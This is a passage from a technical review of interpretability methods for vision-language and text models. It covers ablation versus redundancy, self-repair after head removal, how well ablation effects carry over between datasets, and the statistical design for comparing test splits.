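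Whether an ablation looks harmless also depends on the measure. On synthetic localisation, the noise test gave an accuracy of 100% but a restoration score of only 0.08. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's first choice was "center", which was not a valid answer, but the correct position still ranked first among the four valid ones. Even in the ordinary run, the model's first choice was "center" for 184 pictures, so its perfect baseline on this task depends on restricting the answers to those four.

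Finally, each test examined a single answer token. Salazar and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying the start of a sentence, such as "The star is located at the", and patching those words along with the question. The preferred routes stayed the same, as they did in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. But the model did not write these openings itself, so the test provides little evidence about long descriptions or step-by-step reasoning.

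### Existing redundancy or active compensation

Salazar and colleagues describe the model as rerouting information when they block the direct pathway. Their results on synthetic recognition would look the same if both pathways always contributed to the answer and neither responded to the block.

Suppose a picture shows a circle and the only other possible answer is "square". Let the direct pathway add 8 to the score of "circle" relative to "square", and let the text-mediated pathway add 3. With two possible answers, the softmax turns a score difference $d$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$:

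| Condition | Score difference | Probability of "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 8 + 3 = 11 | 0.99998 |
| Question's states taken from a picture of a square | 8 − 3 = 5 | 0.993 |
| Final token blocked from the image | 3 | 0.953 |
| Question blocked from the image | 8 | 0.9997 |

The answer is correct in every row. When the question's states come from the other picture, the answer still follows the image, and the restoration score is only 0.007. Yet in this example, the text-mediated pathway supplies more than a quarter of the score difference even when the direct pathway is intact. Measuring the difference in raw scores would reveal this contribution, which accuracy and probability obscure.

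The causal mask limits how a model can reroute information. The question's tokens come before the final token and cannot attend to it, so blocking only the final token's attention to the image leaves their states unchanged. The visual information that preserves the answer was therefore already in the states of the question's tokens or the special tokens. Only the final token's computation can change, by taking more from those states or processing them differently.

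Some of that reaction occurs because the knockout gives the remaining tokens larger attention weights. One way to test for further compensation would be to block the image while keeping what the final token takes from the text at its normal value. If the answer stayed the same, existing redundancy would be enough to explain the result. Salazar and colleagues report no such test, but researchers have run similar ones on text-only models.

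### Self-repair in language models

The idea that networks compensate for ablations comes from research on text-only models. An early case was a circuit in GPT-2 small. When researchers removed the attention heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, other heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family.

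They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes after an ablation, including any changes in later layers. If later layers did not react, removing a layer near the end should cost about as much as its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap:

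$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer contributing more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word and did so less after the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

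Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the correct word's score rose after the head's removal. They identified two mechanisms, neither of which requires a dedicated backup:

- **Normalisation.** Before the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. This offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as only a rough indication.
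- **Anti-erasure.** A later neuron may partly cancel what a head contributes. If the head adds 1 and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations put a model into states it may never reach on real input, and that self-repair may be an accidental result of this. They advise against replacing outputs with zeros because doing so can change the norm of the residual stream more than other ablations do.

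*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backup heads in GPT-2 small change their behaviour when the main heads are removed. Removing the three main name-copying heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight heads at their ordinary outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads had therefore changed their behaviour in a way that helped preserve the lead, which redundancy with fixed contributions cannot explain.

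A changed output does not have to mean that the model detects damage and switches to a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair releases a connection that was active all along. They varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of only deleting it, and described a later unit's contribution to the answer as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

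The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a unit contributes 2 on its own and has a slope $\gamma$ of −3. It then contributes 2 − 3 = −1 in the ordinary run and 2 when the signal is removed. The unit seems to switch from hindering the answer to helping it, although its own contribution and its slope have not changed.

In four text-only models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later units that the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. But the evidence covers only one task and one answer position. It is also compatible with Gong and colleagues' result, since a backup can follow a fixed rule and still change its output when given a new input.

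Patching and ablation can disagree even when no other component changes in response. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified network in which the components' contributions add up. Patching replaces a component's contribution on the current input with its contribution on another input, while deleting the component only removes its current contribution. For example, suppose two components each contribute −1 on the current input and 3 on the other, and the sign of the total decides the answer. The total is initially −2. Patching either component changes it to 3 − 1 = 2, which reverses the answer, but deleting either one changes it to −1, which leaves the answer the same.

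Gong and colleagues also removed the main and backup heads together, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The corresponding test in an image-text model would block both pathways, then the special tokens too. But removing more components can also do less damage. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that ablating all of GPT-2 small's heads harmed the name-copying task less than ablating only the heads in the known circuit.

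### Compensation in image-text models

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) measured compensation between the image encoder and the language model in LLaVA-type models. They tested how well the models identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, from the image patches that show them. An isolated ear can be hard to recognise, so its patches usually need information from the rest of the animal.

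Their data contained 2,840 part regions in 567 photographs. After each layer of the language model, they converted the states of a region's image tokens into word probabilities and found the rank of the correct word, such as "ear". The score for a patch is

$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}$$

A region's score is that of its best patch. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a word ranked first scores 1 and a word ranked tenth scores 0.78. The intact 7- and 13-billion-parameter models averaged about 0.8 or more.

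Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image:

| Where they blocked attention | Effect on identifying the part |
|---|---|
| Language model only | Slightly worse |
| Image encoder only | Worse, but much closer to the intact model than with both blocked |
| Both | Much worse |

The first row suggests that the language model's attention among image patches hardly matters. Comparing the other two rows shows that this attention can recover much of the context the encoder has not supplied. The largest model tested, LLaVA-1.5-13B, recovered almost completely when the block covered only the encoder's last six layers. Blocking 18 or all 24 layers left a lasting loss, so the language model could not replace some of the encoder's early visual processing.

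The timing of the recovery is evidence that it depends on more than having two fixed copies of the same information. In the intact 13B model, scores rise sharply at two depths in the language model. As Takishita and colleagues blocked more of the encoder, both rises moved to later layers. The language model was therefore processing the weaker input differently, although its weights had not changed. These experiments concern attention within the image and measure what the image tokens' states contain, so they do not show whether the final answer would also recover.

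Compensation can also hide the importance of heads that a model learned to use during further training. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B after training had improved their comparisons between images. A small set of heads was enough for a large part of the improvement. But in models whose training had not been limited to those heads, restoring the heads' original attention removed only 13% to 17% of Qwen's gain and 2% to 5% of InternVL's. The researchers attribute the remaining gain to additional routes that compensate when the heads are reset.

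## Whether an ablation result holds on other data

Written as a function of both the component $c$ and the test set $D$, the effect of an ablation is

$$E(c,D)=S(D)-S_{-c}(D)$$

where $S(D)$ is the full model's score and $S_{-c}(D)$ the score without the component. The change in this effect from one test set to another is a difference of differences:

$$E(c,D_2)-E(c,D_1)=\big[S(D_2)-S_{-c}(D_2)\big]-\big[S(D_1)-S_{-c}(D_1)\big]$$

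In gSCAN, removing cross-modal attention lowered the score by 38.8 points on split IV and raised it by 37.6 on split VI, a difference of 76.4 points. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison within a model's output. It subtracts a head's average effect on the probability of other words from its average effect on the probability of hallucinated words, which identifies heads that contribute mainly to hallucination.

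### Why the effect changes

A component may matter more on one test set because the task there needs the information it carries. The model may also do the same task differently on different inputs, as Qwen3-VL did when locating objects in synthetic pictures and in photographs. Alternatively, a floor or ceiling effect may distort the comparison.

An experiment in *Seen but Unsaid* shows how to tell some of these cases apart. The model sees two images and has to choose which of four points in the second matches a marked point in the first. The heads under test let the second image's tokens attend to the first image, so this is attention between images rather than between image and text. The researchers chose 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B using synthetic pictures with exact copies of shapes. They then spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image and tested 500 items of each of three kinds:

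| What the model has to match | Accuracy before (%) | Loss (points) | Loss as a share of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same shape | 41.2 | 17.2 | 106% |
| Points in two views of the same scene | 76.2 | 32.2 | 63% |
| The same part on two different objects | 46.6 | 2.2 | 10% |

Ablating the heads removed a larger share of the model's above-chance accuracy on shapes than on scenes, although the drop in percentage points was almost twice as large for scenes. Accuracy on shapes fell to 24%, about what guessing would give, so it could hardly have fallen further.

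The model had 21.6 points to lose on different objects, so a floor effect can't explain the small loss there. Removing control sets of heads lowered that score by up to 2.0 points, nearly as much as removing the chosen heads. The chosen heads also distinguished the right match poorly on this task. The correct option gave the marked point only 1.3 times as much attention as the wrong options did, compared with 10.4 times for copied shapes. Training only these heads' queries and keys raised accuracy on different objects from 43% to 71%. The heads could therefore support this task, although the original model hardly relied on them for it.

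### When familiar data cannot show which rule a model learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied models that perform equally well on familiar data but differ on new data. All their models are text-only, so the results do not directly concern cross-modal attention.

They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Every valid training string satisfied both rules, and every invalid one broke both. The new test strings, such as ")(", had equal counts but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave different answers.

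All the models got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On the new strings, 24% of the models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 models, all with one layer, classified the new strings by their first symbol.

Li and colleagues then looked for heads whose attention reflected nesting. They called a position a violation if more parentheses had closed than opened by that point. To qualify, a head had to separate violations from other positions on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. There were two main types:

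- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violations if the string's last position is one, and to the other positions if it is not.

Of the models with such heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both. The heads predicted behaviour on new strings well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the models that followed the rule this often had no such head.

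Li and colleagues ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On new strings, the ablation made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less often, as one would expect, but it made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more often, even though these heads also predicted nesting. Across models, the effects on ordinary and new strings correlated at only 0.24.

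The pattern was the same when they ablated one head at a time or used average attention patterns, but it depended on how they classified the heads. The opposite effects appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to favouring violations. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablation tended to make models with either type of head follow the nesting rule less often.

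Every new string is invalid under the nesting rule, so an ablation that only made a model reject more strings would also raise its score. But half of the ordinary strings are valid, and accuracy on them barely changed, so a general tendency to reject is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A simpler explanation may be that the ordinary strings never required the attention patterns that the ablation removed. Counting is enough to classify every ordinary string correctly, and a model can count while attending equally to all tokens.

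The second part of the study used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 models, at least one early head attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary on ordinary sentences. These models were more likely to form the new questions correctly, but ablating the heads had almost no effect, with an average change of −0.7 points with equal attention and +0.2 points with average attention. Both 95% intervals included zero. The presence of these heads predicted how a model would generalise, but neither ablation showed that the model needed them to generalise that way.

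### Blocking image tokens on three benchmarks

Vision-language models also differ in how much the same kind of knockout harms them on different datasets. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, scored each image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B by

$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\max_j a_{ij}^{\ell}$$

where $a_{ij}^{\ell}$ is the attention between image token $i$ and text token $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. A token scores high if, in most layers, at least one text token attends to it strongly. They then blocked attention between the text and either the highest- or the lowest-scoring image tokens. Other image tokens could still attend to the blocked ones, so some of the information could reach the text indirectly.

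The researchers tested questions about real-world scenes (RealWorldQA), text in photographs (TextVQA) and object counts (CountBench). Performance remained stable even when they blocked the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens. Blocking the highest-scoring 10%, about 58 tokens, cut the TextVQA score by more than half, from the full model's 47.8% to below 24%. Performance fell less on questions about medium-sized and large objects.

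Liu and colleagues explain that reading text often depends on small details, which a few tokens may hold. Differences in scoring could also contribute, since guessing works more often on questions that offer a choice of answers than on TextVQA. The extra weight that a knockout gives the remaining tokens may also vary between datasets. Measuring the score without an image and the share of attention removed on each dataset would help separate these explanations.

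They also counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly under any of several masks, which raised the score on RealWorldQA from 55.6% to 61.6%. Blocking image tokens therefore corrects some answers. But choosing the best mask for each image required knowing the right answer, so the gain doesn't show that any single mask would improve the average.

### How well rankings of heads carry over

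Kadir and Sonntag measured how much the set of top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B changes when one part of the selection procedure changes. These are about 9% of the model's heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about nine heads.

| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but a different half of the data | 96 to 99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
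| Tokens whose attention they measured | 49 (median) |

The ranking was similar for comics and photographs. It changed much more when the prompt changed from "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" to "Find the truck."

These rankings are based on attention, so their overlap doesn't show whether an ablation's effect also holds on other data. Kadir and Sonntag tested this on eight benchmarks that shared no images or prompts with the selection data. They chose heads using the attention of the question's words, then blocked those heads' attention to the image. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.14 to 0.23 more than it did on a control input. For random heads from the same layers, the difference was 0.01 to 0.02, but each comparison used only one random set.

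Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, also chose heads on one dataset and ablated them on another. They gave four models several photographs and a question about one of the photographs. They ranked the heads by how often each head attended most to the right photograph, and also by how well a small trained network could identify that photograph from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

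The attention ranking transferred well to a separate benchmark, Visual Haystacks. With ten photographs, a single head's attention identified the right one 79% to 84% of the time. But attending to the right photograph did not make a head important for the answer. Zeroing up to 30 of the heads in both rankings lowered accuracy most consistently. Zeroing heads from only the attention ranking had a weaker effect, and zeroing those from only the output ranking did little more harm than zeroing random heads. With 50 photographs the effects shrank, probably because the full models were already near the 50% expected from guessing.

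Whether an ablation result holds on other data also depends on how similar the datasets are. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) selected 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B for each of six image classification datasets, based on how well the words for the classes explained the heads' outputs. They then reversed the sign of those outputs and tested the model on all six datasets. Reversing heads chosen on one digit dataset did more damage on another digit dataset than on unrelated images, and two datasets of aerial and satellite images showed the same pattern. Reversing the digit heads also harmed recognition of traffic signs, some of which contain numbers. Reversing an output changes the head's contribution by twice as much as zeroing it and may push the model towards a wrong answer, so the damage may overstate how much the model needs these heads.

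A selection of components may also fail on other data because it depends too much on the examples used to make it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in image-only and text-only networks by repeating the selection 1,000 times on random subsets of the examples. For images, they kept only components chosen in more than 95% of runs. This raised the accuracy of an image classifier with only the selected components from 60% to 94% on unusually difficult photographs.

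That figure needs some caution, since the full network scored only 7% on the same photographs. Anani and colleagues also tested each class's components only on images of that class, so components that made the network favour that class for any image would score well too. With these settings, their mathematical guarantee covers only adding, removing or replacing one example in the selection data, not transfer to a new dataset.

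### A design for comparing splits

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some heads' attention to the image matters more for questions about position than for questions about colour. The researcher could ask both kinds of question about both photographs and synthetic scenes. This gives four test sets, so the pictures and the task can be varied independently.

| What to include | What it guards against |
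|---|---|
| Separate examples for choosing the heads and for testing them | Heads that looked important by chance |
| The full score, the ablated score and the score without an image on every test set | Floor and ceiling effects |
| The gap in raw scores between the right answer and the best wrong one | Changes too small to alter the answer |
| At least 20 random sets of heads, matched by layer and attention to the image | General damage that happens to hurt one task more |
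| A second way of replacing the heads' contribution | Results that come from the replacement |
| A new selection on each test set and on random subsets of it | Rankings that depend on a few examples |
| Several training runs, if the ablation involves retraining | The accidents of one run |

Using separate examples for selection matters for the same reason as in Huang's audit of GPT-2. Whether results differ between test sets can depend on which values replace the ablated ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether sets of components in text-only models work better on the group of inputs used to find them than on other groups. They did in every model when the replacement values came from other examples (p ≤ 0.028), but with average values the advantage was not significant in any model. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

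Repeating the selection also shows whether there were enough examples. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), the components selected in image models varied with the random seed and became more stable as the dataset grew.

Training runs can differ even more on new data. In the parentheses experiment, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the training data shifted accuracy on new strings by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases. Five runs per variant is a reasonable minimum. Researchers should calculate the difference between test sets within each run before averaging, because a run's scores on the two sets may rise or fall together.

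For a trained model, the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions. Score each question 1 if the ablation makes a correct answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer correct, and 0 otherwise. The effect is the average of these values. If the two sets contain separate questions and images, the standard error of the difference between effects is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

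where $s$ is the standard deviation of the values in a set and $n$ the number of questions. If the ablation changes whether the answer is correct on 20% of questions, $s^2$ is at most 0.2. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error is then up to 2.8 points and the 95% interval about ±5.5. With 100 questions, the interval widens to about ±12. If both sets use the same images, the researcher should resample whole images with all their questions to estimate the error.

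Existing studies are often too small to show whether an ablation's effect differs between datasets. When Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed 20 heads in PaliGemma, accuracy fell by 17 points on captions and not at all on questions. If they used 100 to 200 images for each task, the standard error of that 17-point difference is roughly 6 to 9 points, treating the four scores (each task with and without suppression) as independent. The difference would then be 1.9 to 2.7 standard errors, so it might not be significant.

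The researcher should also calculate the same difference between test sets for every random set of heads and see where the chosen set ranks. Testing many chosen sets requires more random sets for comparison. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 random sets per test, this raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.048 to 0.57. The best result needs at least 239 random sets to reach the 5% level.
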